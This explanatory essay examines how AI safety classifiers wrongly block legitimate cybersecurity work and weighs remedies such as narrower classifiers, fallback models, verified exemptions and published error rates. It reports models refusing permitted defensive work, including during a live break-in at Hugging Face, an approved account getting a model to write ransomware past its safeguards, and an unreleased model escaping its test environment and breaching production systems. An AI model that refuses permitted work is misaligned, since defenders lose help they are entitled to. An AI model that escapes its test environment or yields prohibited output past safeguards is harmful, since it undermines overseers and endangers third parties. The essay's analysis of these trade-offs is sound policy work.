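The best-documented case of a blocked researcher predates Fable. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a blog post about red-team work, describes a researcher asking Claude Code in April about new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the question as a violation of its usage policy. The researcher applied to the Cyber Verification Program, and a few days later Anthropic approved the account for dual-use work, but not for ransomware.

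The blocked question about settings fell in a gray area, because attackers can abuse Git hooks to run their own code. But the safeguards then let the approved account get Opus 4.7 to write ransomware, one of the clearest examples of a task Anthropic prohibits for everyone. The post concludes that the verification process "wasn't exactly robust". This was one account on an older model, months before Anthropic introduced Fable's stricter classifiers.

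The other case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Bianco (2026) describes it in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat research group, Talos. In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its safeguards deliberately removed when the model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's staff asked their usual cloud-hosted model to help investigate, but it refused. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed their response.

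This shows that a safeguard can stop the victim of an attack from investigating it, while the attacking model has no such limits. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether an account approved for defensive work would also have been refused.

Most of the other evidence is opinion or anecdote. In June, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* relayed complaints from security researchers that Fable 5 blocked harmless prompts and even simple code analysis, which they blamed on keyword filters. Anthropic describes its classifiers as working quite differently, but a researcher who sees only the block can't tell what triggered it. In September, a commenter who claimed to be in Anthropic's verification program wrote that Fable was still unusable for detection engineering (writing rules that spot attacks). paddo, who collected this and one other comment, calls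 them "two anecdotes, not a survey".

Bianco's general argument is also opinion, though he is close to the work. He calls the friction that safeguards cause for legitimate security work the "safety penalty". He argues that each refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. He thinks this was acceptable when models with safeguards were far more capable than the alternatives, but no longer is.

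### When a break-in is under way

A wrong block does little harm in a planned code review. By the earlier estimate, it takes about 101 days to patch a flaw and install the fix, so an analyst who loses an afternoon to a refusal delays the fix by less than 1%. Attackers probably aren't using the flaw yet, and the analyst can ask a colleague or try another tool the next morning.

If a wrong block delays defenders during a break-in, the attacker can use that time to reach more machines, copy data or delete backups. In April, attackers used a compromised supplier, Context.ai, to get into the account of an employee at the web hosting company Vercel, and from there into Vercel's production systems. The post *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* quotes Vercel's chief executive as saying the group had moved with "surprising velocity". He strongly suspected,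 but had not established, that AI had helped them.

Wrong blocks are probably also more common during a break-in. A responder has to give the model the attacker's scripts and malware and ask what they do, and perhaps where the attacker is likely to go next. Much of this looks to a classifier like preparation for an attack. The responder can't wait for approval, since even Anthropic's fastest verification tier has a target of two days. An organization that might need such help has to apply before a break-in happens.

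### Why defenders turn to open-weight models

Security teams can avoid several of these problems by using an open-weight model. They can choose one that rarely refuses and run it on their own computers, without sending evidence of a break-in to another company. It also can't be withdrawn overnight, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in June.

Bianco recommends "operational sovereignty", meaning that the security team, not its AI supplier, has the final say over what its AI may do. He says the team should either keep a second model ready for when the first refuses, or use one that doesn't refuse. He admits that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting such models is its business, and that most organizations lack this expertise.

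In August, Bianco wrote that open models had closed most of the gap in reasoning, but the July test on V8 flaws had already shown that this was too optimistic for writing exploits. The difference may have mattered less for investigating a break-in, which mostly requires reading logs and code. Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap further in November, so a team now gives up less by switching to an open model. There is no count of how many teams have switched.

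A security team's switch to an open-weight model defeats part of the purpose of a closed model's safeguards. Nobody outside the team monitors how it uses the open-weight model, so a rogue employee or an intruder on the team's network could use it for attacks without any developer noticing. The closed model's developer also stops seeing the team's honest security work, and it needs such examples to teach its classifiers what not to block. Saxe's objection that restrictions mainly hinder defenders is strongest here, because the defenders who leave are often the ones the developer most wanted to support.

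### Remedies and the evidence for them

Narrower classifiers have the best evidence so far. Anthropic has made large cuts to its blocks in both cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same figure for Fable 5.1. This is probably the same change, since the two models have the same biological safeguards, according to the system card. If Anthropic could remove most of these blocks within two months without weakening protection, many of them were never necessary, but there is much less evidence about protection than about the number of blocks.

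How well fallback works depends on the task. On an Anthropic test of finding flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so a defender who only wants to find such flaws would do as well with the weaker model. Other tests show a difference. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Fallback helps a programmer whom the classifiers have mistaken for a hacker much more than it helps a penetration tester, because Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback for cybersecurity, also blocks high-risk work.

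Verified exemptions can help the penetration tester. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's test of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed most of the requests only with Daybreak Blue access. In June, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argued that Anthropic had to keep giving vetted teams Mythos-class access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. He expected Fable to become the everyday tool and Mythos the specialist one. The commenter's complaint about detection engineering suggests that defenders with an exemption can still have legitimate work blocked, but the complaint predates the tiers that Anthropic opened in October.

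An exemption from blocking should depend on the user's account, not on what the user types. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it cannot verify.

Faster appeals have the least evidence to support them. When the Git question was blocked, the message linked to an application form, and the approval that came days later covered future work. Anthropic's published targets are also for applications rather than for correcting a single mistake. For emergencies, a developer could let organizations it has already verified lift certain blocks for a day, with every request recorded and reviewed afterward. Someone with a stolen account could abuse this, so the developer would have to confirm the emergency with a known contact at the organization, for example by telephone. No developer has published a trial of such a scheme.

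### What outsiders would need to know

Suppose that loosening a classifier's threshold spares *W* honest sessions from a wrong block and lets *M* more attackers through. If a wrong block costs *c* on average and a missed attack does extra harm *H*, loosening is worthwhile when

*W* × *c* > *M* × *H*.

In an invented example, the change prevents wrong blocks in 10,000 honest sessions, each worth $25 of working time, and lets one attacker through. It is worthwhile if the extra harm the attacker does, *H*, is less than $250,000. *H* excludes harm the attacker could have done with a freely available model. A wrong block in the middle of a break-in may cost thousands of times more than $25, so one average for all users isn't enough.

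Outsiders can't make this calculation from a percentage of sessions or a percentage reduction in blocks. For each version of a model, developers would have to publish:

- the share of defensive sessions blocked, broken down by kind of work and by access tier, with incident response listed separately
- the share of blocks that turn out to be wrong when people check a random sample
- the share of attacks missed when the same skilled testers attack the old and new versions, at the thresholds that real users face
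- the number of complaints about wrong blocks, and how long each correction took

Attackers would learn little from these totals about what triggers a block. A company has an interest in counting its doubtful blocks as correct, so an outside body such as AISI could check the sample of blocked sessions.

Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse. If several teams ran the same defensive tasks on each new model and pooled the results, they could measure wrong blocks without relying on the developer. They could not measure missed attacks this way, so they would still need the developers' figures to judge whether a model that refuses less is also easier to misuse.
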